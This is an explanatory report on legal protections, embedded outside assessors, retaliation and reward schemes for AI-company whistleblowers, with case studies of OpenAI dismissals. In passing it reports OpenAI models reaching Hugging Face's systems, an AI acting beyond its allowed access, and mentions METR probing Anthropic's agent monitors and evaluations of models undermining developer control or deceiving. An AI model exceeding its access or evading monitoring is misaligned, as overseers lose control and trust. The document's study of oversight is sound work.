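An American who reports a suspected crime may have to reveal a trade secret to explain it. Since 2016, the Defend Trade Secrets Act has given her immunity from liability under federal and state trade-secret law in two situations. She may disclose the secret in confidence to a federal, state or local official or to a lawyer, solely to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. She may also include it in a court document filed under seal, which keeps it out of the public record.

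Employers must mention this immunity in contracts that restrict the use of confidential information, or refer to a policy that explains it. An employer that does neither may still sue an employee over a trade secret, but can't recover extra damages or its legal fees from the employee under the Act.

The immunity has several gaps:

- It requires a suspected violation of law. An engineer who reports a grave but legal danger may not have it.
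- It covers American officials, so it may not cover a disclosure to the EU AI Office.
- It does not cover journalists, outside evaluators or independent experts such as those Third Opinion consults.
- It does not excuse someone who broke into files that she had no permission to open.
- It deals with trade-secret law, so a company may still try to sue for breach of contract.

An employee may have to defend against a lawsuit before a court decides whether the immunity applies. In *Unum Group v. Loftus* (2016), an insurance company sued Timothy Loftus, an employee who had taken company documents and given them to his lawyer. Loftus argued that the immunity protected him because he was reporting wrongdoing. A federal judge in Massachusetts refused to dismiss the claim at that early stage because the court did not yet have evidence showing what the documents contained or how he planned to use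 them.

Under the EU Directive, a report that reveals a trade secret is lawful if it meets the Directive's conditions and the employee had reasonable grounds to think she needed to reveal the secret to expose the breach. Authorities may use the secret only as far as they need it to follow up the report. In California, SB 53 exempts reports from covered employees from the state's public-records law, so a competitor can't use that law to get a copy.

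The engineer can protect the company's secrets, and herself, by sending the authority very little. It can understand her concern without the biology questions, the grader's code or anything about how the model works. She can give the two scores, the dates she saw them, the file's name, the part of the safety framework that sets the limit, and where the company keeps the saved answers. The authority can then use its own powers to demand the rest.

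This also avoids spreading dangerous information. The test questions and the model's best answers might help someone make a weapon, and an official who only needs to know that a number changed doesn't need them. However, the company might delete the files before anyone demands them. A lawyer can advise her whether she may keep a copy of what she has already seen, and the immunity covers what she tells the lawyer for this purpose.

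### Evaluators inside the company

An embedded assessor is an outside evaluator with continuing access inside an AI company. In principle, the assessor could solve several of the engineer's problems, because he understands safety tests, can look at the saved answers without taking them out of the building, and doesn't work for the manager who wants to launch. Reporting to him could be a middle route between reporting internally and going to a government agency.

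*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) describes a first trial of the method in March 2026, when one person from METR spent three weeks looking for weaknesses in the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its AI agents. Anthropic fixed one bug within 24 hours of METR finding it. In July and August, METR and Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI investigating how its models had reached Hugging Face's systems. The investigators could not query the model involved or directly access the relevant infrastructure data.

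METR found the bug in March by testing the systems directly. This suggests that assessors can sometimes replace a whistleblower, because they may find a problem before any employee has to risk their job by reporting it. But assessors need to know where to look, and someone inside the company might quickly tell them which of many test results to recheck.

Charnock and colleagues propose that assessors escalate serious findings in three stages:

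1. They report to a senior employee responsible for safety, who must review the findings and oversee the company's response.
2. If the problem is particularly serious or remains unresolved, they go to the board or another independent oversight body.
3. In exceptional cases, such as possible lawbreaking or an imminent threat to safety, they write a largely unredacted report to a government body.

This gives the company a chance to fix the problem quietly without letting one executive suppress it. The first stage has a weakness at Anthropic, though, because Charnock and colleagues suggest the Responsible Scaling Officer as the senior employee. The engineer and the assessors could then both be sending their concerns to the same conflicted person.

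Charnock and colleagues don't specify how serious a concern must be, or how long it must remain unresolved, before assessors may use the next two stages. They also expect companies to resist the government stage while assessments are voluntary, because a company can decline to invite anyone who might report it. They therefore want contracts to preserve assessors' own whistleblowing rights and protect them from retaliation by both the AI company and their own employer.

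A government could make the arrangement compulsory. In nuclear power, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission keeps at least two resident inspectors at every plant, so a worker who talks to one of them is talking to the regulator. METR's assessors work for a private nonprofit. SB 53 protects disclosures to the Attorney General, to federal authorities and to certain people inside the company, and an assessor doesn't clearly belong to any of these groups. A company may also treat an unauthorised conversation with an assessor as a leak, as in OpenAI's dispute with its three dismissed researchers over contact with METR.

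### The terms at Anthropic and OpenAI

The two largest programmes began in October and November 2026. In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), Anthropic promised METR "employee-like access" and said METR would publish the results of its risk assessments. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce as the assessors. The table compares three of these arrangements.

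| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Team and length | Six people, ongoing | Six people, four months | Six weeks |
| Access | Similar to an employee's | Selected models, records and staff | A handful of models and selected evaluations |
| What the company may remove from reports | Non-public information | Confidential information, but not a finding just because it is unfavourable | Non-public information and all results about internal-only models |
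| May the assessor reveal that removals affected its conclusions? | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Anthropic's terms for publishing outside reviews have improved. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) was written for METR under an older agreement that let Anthropic block the review entirely, although Anthropic removed nothing. Under the October terms, Anthropic has no veto, according to *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026). *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that the company can still require redactions of certain sensitive findings.

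A company can still use that power to remove a lot of evidence. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the evaluators could freely share their main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence they had found most informative, saying it wanted to withhold information that could help other developers move faster. METR published a table of important evidence it could and could not discuss, so readers know what METR concluded and roughly what is missing, but they have to trust METR's judgement. This may be enough for a concern like the engineer's, because it is useful for the public to know that the true score exceeded the company's limit, even without seeing the test questions.

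OpenAI's programme is harder for an ordinary employee to use. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that Apollo's assessors must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with anyone who isn't on a pre-approved list. The programme therefore doesn't work for an employee who wants to keep her name from the company. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four organisations seemed to have permission to talk to employees at all, and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages.

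OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to people who aren't on the list, that no standards yet exist for this kind of work, and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. Some control is reasonable, since a company has to know who is discussing its most sensitive models with outsiders. But it could add every employee to the list for discussing safety concerns and still control which documents are shared outside the company.

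Apollo also can't publish information from conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently, according to terms quoted in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026). If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may say so. The restriction protects the company from rumours and does little harm when the assessor can check the records. If an engineer reported an altered score, for example, Apollo could check it against the saved answers, but a tip about what a manager said in a private meeting would probably go unpublished.

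The assessors may not be able to follow up either tip, because neither has a general mandate to look into a biology test. Apollo is examining whether models try to undermine their developers' control, and Transluce is reviewing evaluations of behaviour such as deception. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes Apollo's right to explain these limits publicly as an essential part of the agreement. Apollo has already used that right. EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reported on 4 December that the restrictions could leave Apollo unable to reach a definitive answer even on its own questions.

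Transluce has the clearest route for escalating concerns. Its *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* explains that Transluce staff can take disagreements about access or redactions to OpenAI's executives and then to the Safety and Security Committee, an independent committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. They can also raise concerns with the committee directly. The committee will receive the complete, unredacted findings, so directors will learn about problems with internal-only models that Transluce can't publish. The announced terms don't provide for Transluce to go to a government after that.

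Transluce accepts no payment from OpenAI for the pilot, although OpenAI covers computing costs and must approve the staff who take part. Goodfire is less independent because its main audience is OpenAI's own researchers, and Mowshowitz thinks its role looks much like contract work. That role may produce good safety research, but an employee with a complaint about those researchers would be better off taking it to someone else.

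The companies could turn these programmes into a real reporting route by letting any employee contact an assessor in confidence, allowing assessors to follow up credible safety concerns outside their assigned topics, and promising not to treat these conversations as leaks. This would add little disruption, because the assessors are already in the building with security clearance and company laptops.

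### Bills before Congress

Federal law could give the engineer the same rights in every state. The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, which Senator Grassley introduced in May 2025, would protect employees who report what they reasonably believe is a "substantial and specific" danger to public health, public safety or national security, even if nobody has broken a law. Sayidali and colleagues call it the strongest of the federal proposals.

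Under the bill, an employee could report to someone inside the company with the authority to investigate, or go straight to a regulator, a law enforcement agency or Congress. The bill also covers security failures that could let someone steal advanced AI technology. It would therefore help both the security specialist who foresees ten deaths and the safety researcher who foresees 49, which are too few for SB 53 to cover.

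In June 2026, Grassley and Senator Chris Coons proposed nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill, which Congress treats as legislation it must pass. Sayidali and colleagues think the amendment gave these protections their best chance of reaching a vote, and note that it covers contractors. A broader bipartisan draft, the Great American AI Act, has its own whistleblower section. At the start of December 2026, Congress also had other frontier AI bills before it, but none of these proposals, including Grassley's, had become law.

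Grassley's bill would protect people who warn the government about AI, but it would leave two practical problems. It wouldn't create an office with the expertise to understand their reports, so an urgent one might still sit with an official who can't tell whether a company fixed a faulty grader or falsified a score. Congress would also have to revisit trade secret law. Immunity from trade secret claims currently depends on a suspected violation of law, so an employee who warned about a danger that broke no law might keep her job under the bill but still be sued for revealing how the model works.

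## Retaliation, legal remedies and rewards

Suppose the engineer tells a compliance officer about the altered score, and six weeks later the company fires her for copying a work file to her own laptop. She thinks the company is punishing her for the report, but it says it would have fired anyone who copied the file.

To show retaliation, a whistleblower has to establish three things: that she did something the law protects, such as reporting a suspected violation to the right person (the protected act), that the company harmed her at work, and that it did so because of the protected act (the causal link).

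Whether a report is protected depends partly on who receives it. California's general whistleblower law protects a report to the compliance officer, who can investigate it, but not the same account given to a friend at another AI company. But under *Digital Realty Trust v. Somers*, the federal Dodd-Frank Act's ban on retaliation doesn't protect an engineer who reported to the compliance officer but hadn't gone to the SEC.

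Besides firing a researcher, a company can take away her computing power, move her to a dull project or leave her out of meetings. Someone who can't run experiments has lost much of her job even if her salary stays the same. A company might also punish her by retaliating against her relatives. LawAI points out that SB 53, unlike the EU's directive, doesn't protect relatives, and that spouses in the San Francisco Bay Area often both work in AI.

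The causal link between the report and the punishment is usually the hardest part to prove. Managers seldom write down that they are punishing someone for a report, and the company holds most of the records of how it treats other employees. Almost every employee has also broken some rule, which the company can cite as its reason. These difficulties help explain why investigators substantiated so few of the retaliation reports in the NAVEX data.

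The dismissal may also have two causes. Perhaps the engineer did copy the file, but the company would have given anyone else a warning. In that case, the company disciplined her because she copied the file, and dismissed her instead of warning her because of her report.

### Who has to prove the cause

If a judge finds the engineer's explanation and the company's equally likely, the side with the burden of proof loses.

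According to LawAI, SB 53 reverses the burden of proof for covered employees who suffer retaliation after reporting a catastrophic risk. The reversal also applies to any employee who reports a violation of the Act, such as a salesperson who reports a false safety statement. In a typical reversal, the employee first has to show that her report probably played a part in the company's action against her. The company must then prove that it would have taken the same action without the report.

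A law can also set a higher standard of proof for the company than "more likely than not". If the company had to make a judge 75% sure that it would have dismissed the engineer anyway, it would lose even if the judge thought this was 60% likely. Some companies with honest reasons would therefore lose. The argument for accepting this is that the company can produce evidence the employee can't, because it knows who else copied files and what happened to them. If nine of the last ten people who copied files got a warning, the company will struggle to explain why it dismissed the engineer.

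A company that expects to bear the burden of proof will keep better records, which helps honest managers show why they dismissed someone. But a dishonest manager can also build a record by writing down every small fault as soon as someone makes a report. A judge should therefore give more weight to complaints about the engineer's work from before her report than to a long list of faults begun the week after it.

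### The October 2026 dismissals at OpenAI

By 1 October 2026, OpenAI had dismissed Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, who all worked on safety. Korbak and Balesni had taken part in the company's investigation of how its models reached Hugging Face's systems. Korbak was also the technical contact for METR, an outside investigator OpenAI had brought in, according to *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026).

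OpenAI said its dismissals of three safety researchers "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). In a statement quoted in CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"* (2026), it said that "a thorough investigation found they violated clear policies on handling sensitive information". It told Forlini that it had found a pattern of misconduct, and it didn't link the dismissals to METR or the Hugging Face incident.

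Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* (2026), drawing on the Wall Street Journal, reports that the inquiry began after a September news article about Astra, an OpenAI model. Astra is said to use a design that improves performance but makes its reasoning harder for people to see. OpenAI treated the article as a possible leak, and its security team asked the three researchers to unlock their personal phones and show their chats on Signal, an encrypted messaging app. The company suspected them of passing details of its model designs to Ryan Greenblatt, then a researcher at the safety organisation Redwood Research, partly through disappearing messages.

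If they did this, OpenAI had a serious reason to act. Unlike the two scores in the engineer's case, a model's design could help a competitor copy the model. The company also had reason to worry about spying, because weeks earlier a Saudi national had been arrested on suspicion of bugging sensitive discussions there.

The researchers, Korbak, Wang and Balesni, deny breaking any rules. On 8 October they published *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight bodies. In it they said they were not the source of the Astra article and didn't know who was. They argued that the article had hurt their efforts to get companies to agree on limits for models that are hard to monitor. The table combines the letter with their public statements about the reasons they were given.

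| | Reason OpenAI gave, according to the researcher | The researcher's reply |
|---|---|---|
| Korbak | The way he communicated with METR | Talking to METR was his job, and OpenAI was still writing the rules for the investigation |
| Wang | She had accessed an executive's email | OpenAI gave her access for recruiting, and IT failed to remove it when she asked |
| Balesni | He spoke too much to outside safety organisations | He kept his managers informed, worked with executives and board members, and removed sensitive details before sharing material |

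Wang says she once opened a sensitive email by accident, told the executive within minutes and asked IT again to remove her access. If her account is accurate and complete, dismissal was a very harsh response to a mistake the company had helped cause. But OpenAI may have other evidence about her. Korbak says the company gave him its reason only verbally, so outsiders can't check his memory against a document.

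OpenAI hasn't said publicly what information the three shared, who received it or which rules they broke. The disappearing messages don't settle this, because people use them for ordinary privacy as well as to hide leaks, and neither side can use deleted messages to prove its case. Redwood had helped to investigate the Hugging Face incident that summer, so OpenAI had authorised at least some contact with Redwood, though not necessarily about model designs.

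Twenty Democrats in the House of Representatives, led by Greg Casar, asked OpenAI on 29 October to explain what the researchers had shared, with whom, and why this justified dismissal. They asked for answers by 13 November, according to *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’* (Constantin, 2026). Their letter also cited a New York Times report that two employees had warned executives, months before the Hugging Face incident, that OpenAI wasn't properly monitoring its newest models during tests. Executives reportedly replied that testing had to move fast so that models could ship on time. The two warnings would be strong evidence that OpenAI ignored a concern, but they would support a retaliation claim only if OpenAI later punished one of the employees who gave them.

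The researchers might not have a retaliation claim under SB 53, even if everything in their letter is true and OpenAI treated them unfairly. They clearly suffered a harm, but it is doubtful that they did anything the Act protects. The Act does not list METR or Greenblatt as recipients, and the researchers describe these contacts as normal safety work, which is different from reporting wrongdoing. An objection that one of them made to a manager might qualify if it concerned a violation or a catastrophic danger.

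Their colleagues may be frightened either way. The researchers wrote that if people can suddenly be fired for conduct that was normal a month earlier, "everyone at OpenAI is left guessing where the line is". OpenAI could reduce this fear without revealing secrets by saying what kind of conduct it punished, for example whether it objected to what the three shared or to the app they used.

### Two earlier dismissals

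OpenAI fired the researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner in April 2024 over an alleged leak. According to Free Press Journal, he disputed this and said he had only shared a harmless brainstorming document with three outside researchers. OpenAI also fired a second researcher at the same time, and The Decoder's *OpenAI fires two AI safety researchers for alleged leaks* reported that it was unknown what either man had allegedly leaked.

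OpenAI dismissed Ryan Beiermeister, a safety executive, in January 2026 after she objected to a product launch. She and the company still disagree about whether her objection was the reason.

An independent reader could settle much of Aschenbrenner's dispute by reading the document and judging whether it was sensitive. Beiermeister's dispute is harder to resolve because it depends on the motives of the people who dismissed her. It is also unclear whether her objection was legally protected, since an employee can oppose a launch without alleging a violation or a danger that the law covers.

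### When enforcing information rules is legitimate

A company may punish people who leak its secrets, including people who have raised safety concerns. Otherwise anyone could protect themselves from discipline by making a report before leaking. The punishment becomes retaliation when it is harsher than the company would have given someone who did the same thing but had never complained.

Nobody can observe that other person directly, but the company's treatment of similar cases is good evidence. Suppose 40 employees discussed work with outsiders through disappearing messages, and the company dismissed only the three who had criticised its safety practices. This would look very much like retaliation if all 40 had shared equally sensitive information, but not if the other 37 had discussed only lunch plans and conference talks. Casar's letter asked whether OpenAI had dismissed others who raised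 concerns or talked to safety groups. It would be at least as useful to know whether OpenAI had kept employees who broke the same rules but had never raised a concern.

A company can also enforce a rule consistently while searching for violations selectively. Suppose 100 of its 500 employees break a messaging rule. The company checks the phones of ten critics, finds that two broke the rule and dismisses both. It can truthfully say that it dismisses everyone it catches, but the other 98 keep their jobs because nobody checked their phones. So an investigator needs to know both what the company found and why it searched these people. In OpenAI's case, a news article reportedly started the inquiry. That is a legitimate reason to look for a leak, but it doesn't show whether the company searched everyone who could have been the source.

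The timing of a dismissal is less useful as evidence of retaliation than people expect. METR published its report on the Hugging Face incident in late August, the Astra article appeared on 1 September, and the dismissals had happened by 1 October. OpenAI could have been punishing contact with METR or looking for a leak, and the dates fit both explanations. Timing is more informative if the company started investigating an employee before she made her report, because the report then can't have caused the investigation.

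The timing of dismissals is also more useful as evidence across many cases. Suppose a company dismisses 5% of its staff each year, and 50 employees make reports. By chance alone, about 0.2 of them would be dismissed in the month after reporting, and three or more would be dismissed in only about one in 800 such groups. Three dismissals would be a strong reason to investigate. They wouldn't prove retaliation, since some people may report because they already expect to lose their jobs, as employees did in the experiment by Mechtenberg and colleagues.

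It should also matter whether the employee could have known the rule. Korbak and colleagues asked OpenAI to set out clearly how staff may work with outside safety organisations. A useful rule would specify which information employees may share, with whom, through which apps and with whose approval. This would protect the company's secrets as well as its staff, because someone who shared a model design could no longer say the limits were unclear.

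The most practical safeguard is an independent review before the company dismisses anyone who has recently raised a safety concern. A board committee, or an outside lawyer whom it chooses, could take these steps:

1. Ask the company which rule the employee broke and what evidence it has.
2. Put every allegation to the employee and hear her answer.
3. Compare the proposed punishment with what happened to others who did something similar.
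4. Find out whether anyone involved in the decision was a subject of her report.
5. Give the board a written opinion before the dismissal takes effect.

The company can suspend a suspected leaker's access to its systems on the first day of the review and keep paying her until it ends. For someone on $500,000 a year, a week's pay is about $10,000, which is small compared with the harm of wrongly dismissing a safety researcher and frightening the rest of her team.

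The reviewer could examine secrets that the company can't show the public. Korbak and colleagues say that people at OpenAI were also circulating an allegation about a shared board-level memo, and that nobody had ever put it to them. Under this procedure, the allegation would play no part in the decision unless they had a chance to answer it. A company could still mislead the reviewer by withholding records, so the reviewer should be able to request them directly from IT.

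### Do most retaliation cases follow internal reports?

Advocates for whistleblowers often say that more than 90% of retaliation cases follow internal reports. The 95% figure that AIWI cites comes from cases documented by the SEC, so it mainly reflects disputes about finance and covers only cases the SEC learned of.

It is the share of punished employees who had reported internally, not the share of internal reporters who are punished. Suppose 1,000 employees have a concern, and retaliation is equally common whichever route they choose:

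| | Report internally first | Go straight to the SEC |
|---|---|---|
| Employees | 950 | 50 |
| Suffer retaliation | 95 | 5 |
| Risk of retaliation | 10% | 10% |
| Known to the SEC | 95 | 50 |

Here 95% of retaliation cases follow an internal report simply because most people report internally first.

The last row shows that relying only on the SEC's files can also distort the comparison. In this example, the 855 people who reported internally without retaliation never contact the SEC because the company dealt with their concerns. The files would therefore include 95 internal reporters, all of whom suffered retaliation, and 50 direct reporters, of whom five did. Internal reporting would look ten times as risky, although the true risks are equal. The same distortion is a reason to distrust the sixfold risk suggested by comparing the 95% figure with the SEC's award winners.

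Internal reporting may still be riskier. A manager can punish only someone he suspects, and he may never learn of a confidential tip to the SEC. But a company may react more angrily if it discovers that an employee went to a regulator. To find out which route is riskier, someone would have to follow people who used each one, including those whose reports caused no trouble. An AI company could do this for its own internal channel by counting how many employees left, lost a promotion or received a worse review within a year of reporting, and comparing the results with those of similar colleagues. It could publish the totals once there were enough reports to avoid identifying anyone.

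### What each remedy can repair

If the engineer wins her case, the court must decide what the company owes her. Each possible remedy addresses a different part of the harm.

| Remedy | What it does | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Reinstatement | Gives her back her job | She may have to work with the people she accused |
| Damages | Pays for what she lost | Shares in a private company are hard to value |
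| Injunction | Orders the company to stop retaliating | She needs good evidence early |
| State fine | Punishes the company | At most $10,000 per violation in California |
| Ban on forced arbitration | Lets her take the case to a public court | Doesn't make retaliation easier to prove |

Reinstatement could be difficult for the engineer, even though reversing the dismissal seems like the fairest remedy. She worked with only four other people who had access to the results, and one of them may have changed the score. If the case takes two years, the team may no longer exist, and she will have missed several generations of models. The right to return is still useful in a settlement, because a company that doesn't want her back may pay more to avoid reinstating her.

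To compensate a whistleblower who loses her job, damages have to cover lost shares as well as salary. Suppose she earns a salary of $400,000 a year and also loses $1.5 million in unvested shares. If a court awards her two years' salary, she gets $800,000 and is still $1.5 million short. Even full compensation may not repair her career if other AI companies won't hire her. Lukasz Krupski, for example, remained unemployed after winning his cases.

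An injunction can help sooner than damages. LawAI says SB 53 lets employees ask for one, and a judge can grant some injunctions before the case ends. For example, a judge could order the company to restore the engineer's access to her work while the court considers her claim. She would have to persuade the judge before seeing most of the company's records, so she would need to keep a dated account of what she reported and what happened afterwards, without taking confidential files.

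California's Labor Commissioner can fine a company up to $10,000 for retaliation. A large frontier developer has annual revenue of more than $500 million, so the fine is less than 0.002% of its revenue. In the example where a delayed launch costs $1 million a day, the maximum fine equals the cost of about 14 minutes of delay. LawAI contrasts this with the $1 million maximum for other violations of SB 53, so a company could face a penalty 100 times as large for a misleading safety statement as for punishing the employee who reported it.

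LawAI thinks a lawsuit by the employee may deter companies more than the fine. But the company will also consider how likely she is to sue and win. If half of the employees who suffer retaliation sue, half of those win, and each winner receives $1 million, the company's expected cost is $250,000 for each employee it retaliates against, plus legal fees. An executive who thinks one dismissal will keep the rest of the team quiet, and so avoid a $2 million delay, might still consider it worthwhile. Personal consequences for the executive, such as losing a bonus, could deter him more than a cost to the company.

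A forced arbitration clause in an employment contract requires an employee to take any dispute to a private arbitrator instead of a court. Arbitration can be faster and cheaper, but it usually keeps the evidence out of public view, so if a company retaliates against five people in turn, each may believe she is the only one. A ban on forced arbitration would still let an employee choose arbitration after a dispute began, when she could judge whether speed or publicity mattered more to her.

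Outside evaluators have fewer remedies. LawAI notes that SB 53 doesn't protect evaluation companies from retaliation, even when they take part in a government investigation. An AI company that disliked an evaluator's findings could decline to renew the contract, and the evaluator would have no claim under SB 53.

### Whether to pay people for reporting

Legal remedies help only employees who suffer retaliation and can prove it. Rewards, like those the SEC pays after successful enforcement, compensate employees for the risk they took in reporting, even if no retaliation followed.

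Paying rewards only after successful enforcement encourages true reports much more than false ones. This weakens the main objection to rewards, which is that money will attract false reports. Suppose an engineer thinks that reporting gives her a 10% chance of losing $2 million in pay and shares, an expected loss of $200,000. If an authority offers $1 million for a report that leads to a penalty, a true report with a 30% chance of success is worth $300,000 to her on average. An invented accusation with a 1% chance of success is worth only $10,000, and she still risks her job.

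The experiment by Mechtenberg and colleagues supports this indirectly. Job protection acted as a reward in the experiment, and employees invented far fewer accusations when they received it only for confirmed reports. This condition barely affected honest participants, who knew the truth, but it might discourage an AI employee who is honestly unsure.

Paying rewards only for successful tips doesn't deter people with nothing to lose from sending weak ones. For someone who sends tips anonymously from home, even a tiny chance of $1 million may be worth an hour's work, and with an AI agent a tip may take only seconds. Two people sent the SEC more than half of its tips in one year, so even a few senders can create a lot of work. An authority can limit the extra work by grouping tips from the same sender and checking them together. It could also make a reward conditional on details that only an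 insider would know, such as the name of the file containing the first score.

The SEC's scheme would be hard to copy for AI safety because penalties don't match the danger. If California paid the engineer 20% of the maximum penalty for one violation of SB 53, she would receive $200,000. With a 30% chance of success, the expected value of that reward would be $60,000, well below her expected loss of $200,000. If the EU paid the same share of a €600 million fine, she would receive €120 million, far more than enough to justify the risk.

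Paying whistleblowers a share of the penalty also gives them a reason to report late. If the engineer reports nine days before the launch and another team corrects the score, there may be no violation, and so no penalty or reward. If she waits until the company has misled the public and customers have been harmed, the penalty, and therefore her reward, may be much larger. A fixed payment for a substantiated safety report would avoid this, because she would receive the same amount whether or not anyone got hurt.

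The company could offer such a payment itself. Paying $50,000 for a report that uncovers a falsified safety result would cost as much as 72 minutes of delay in the earlier example. The company would have to exclude people who created the problem, so that a tester couldn't alter a score and then collect money for reporting it. It would also need to pay the reporter without revealing her name to the managers she had accused, for example through the outside hotline vendor.
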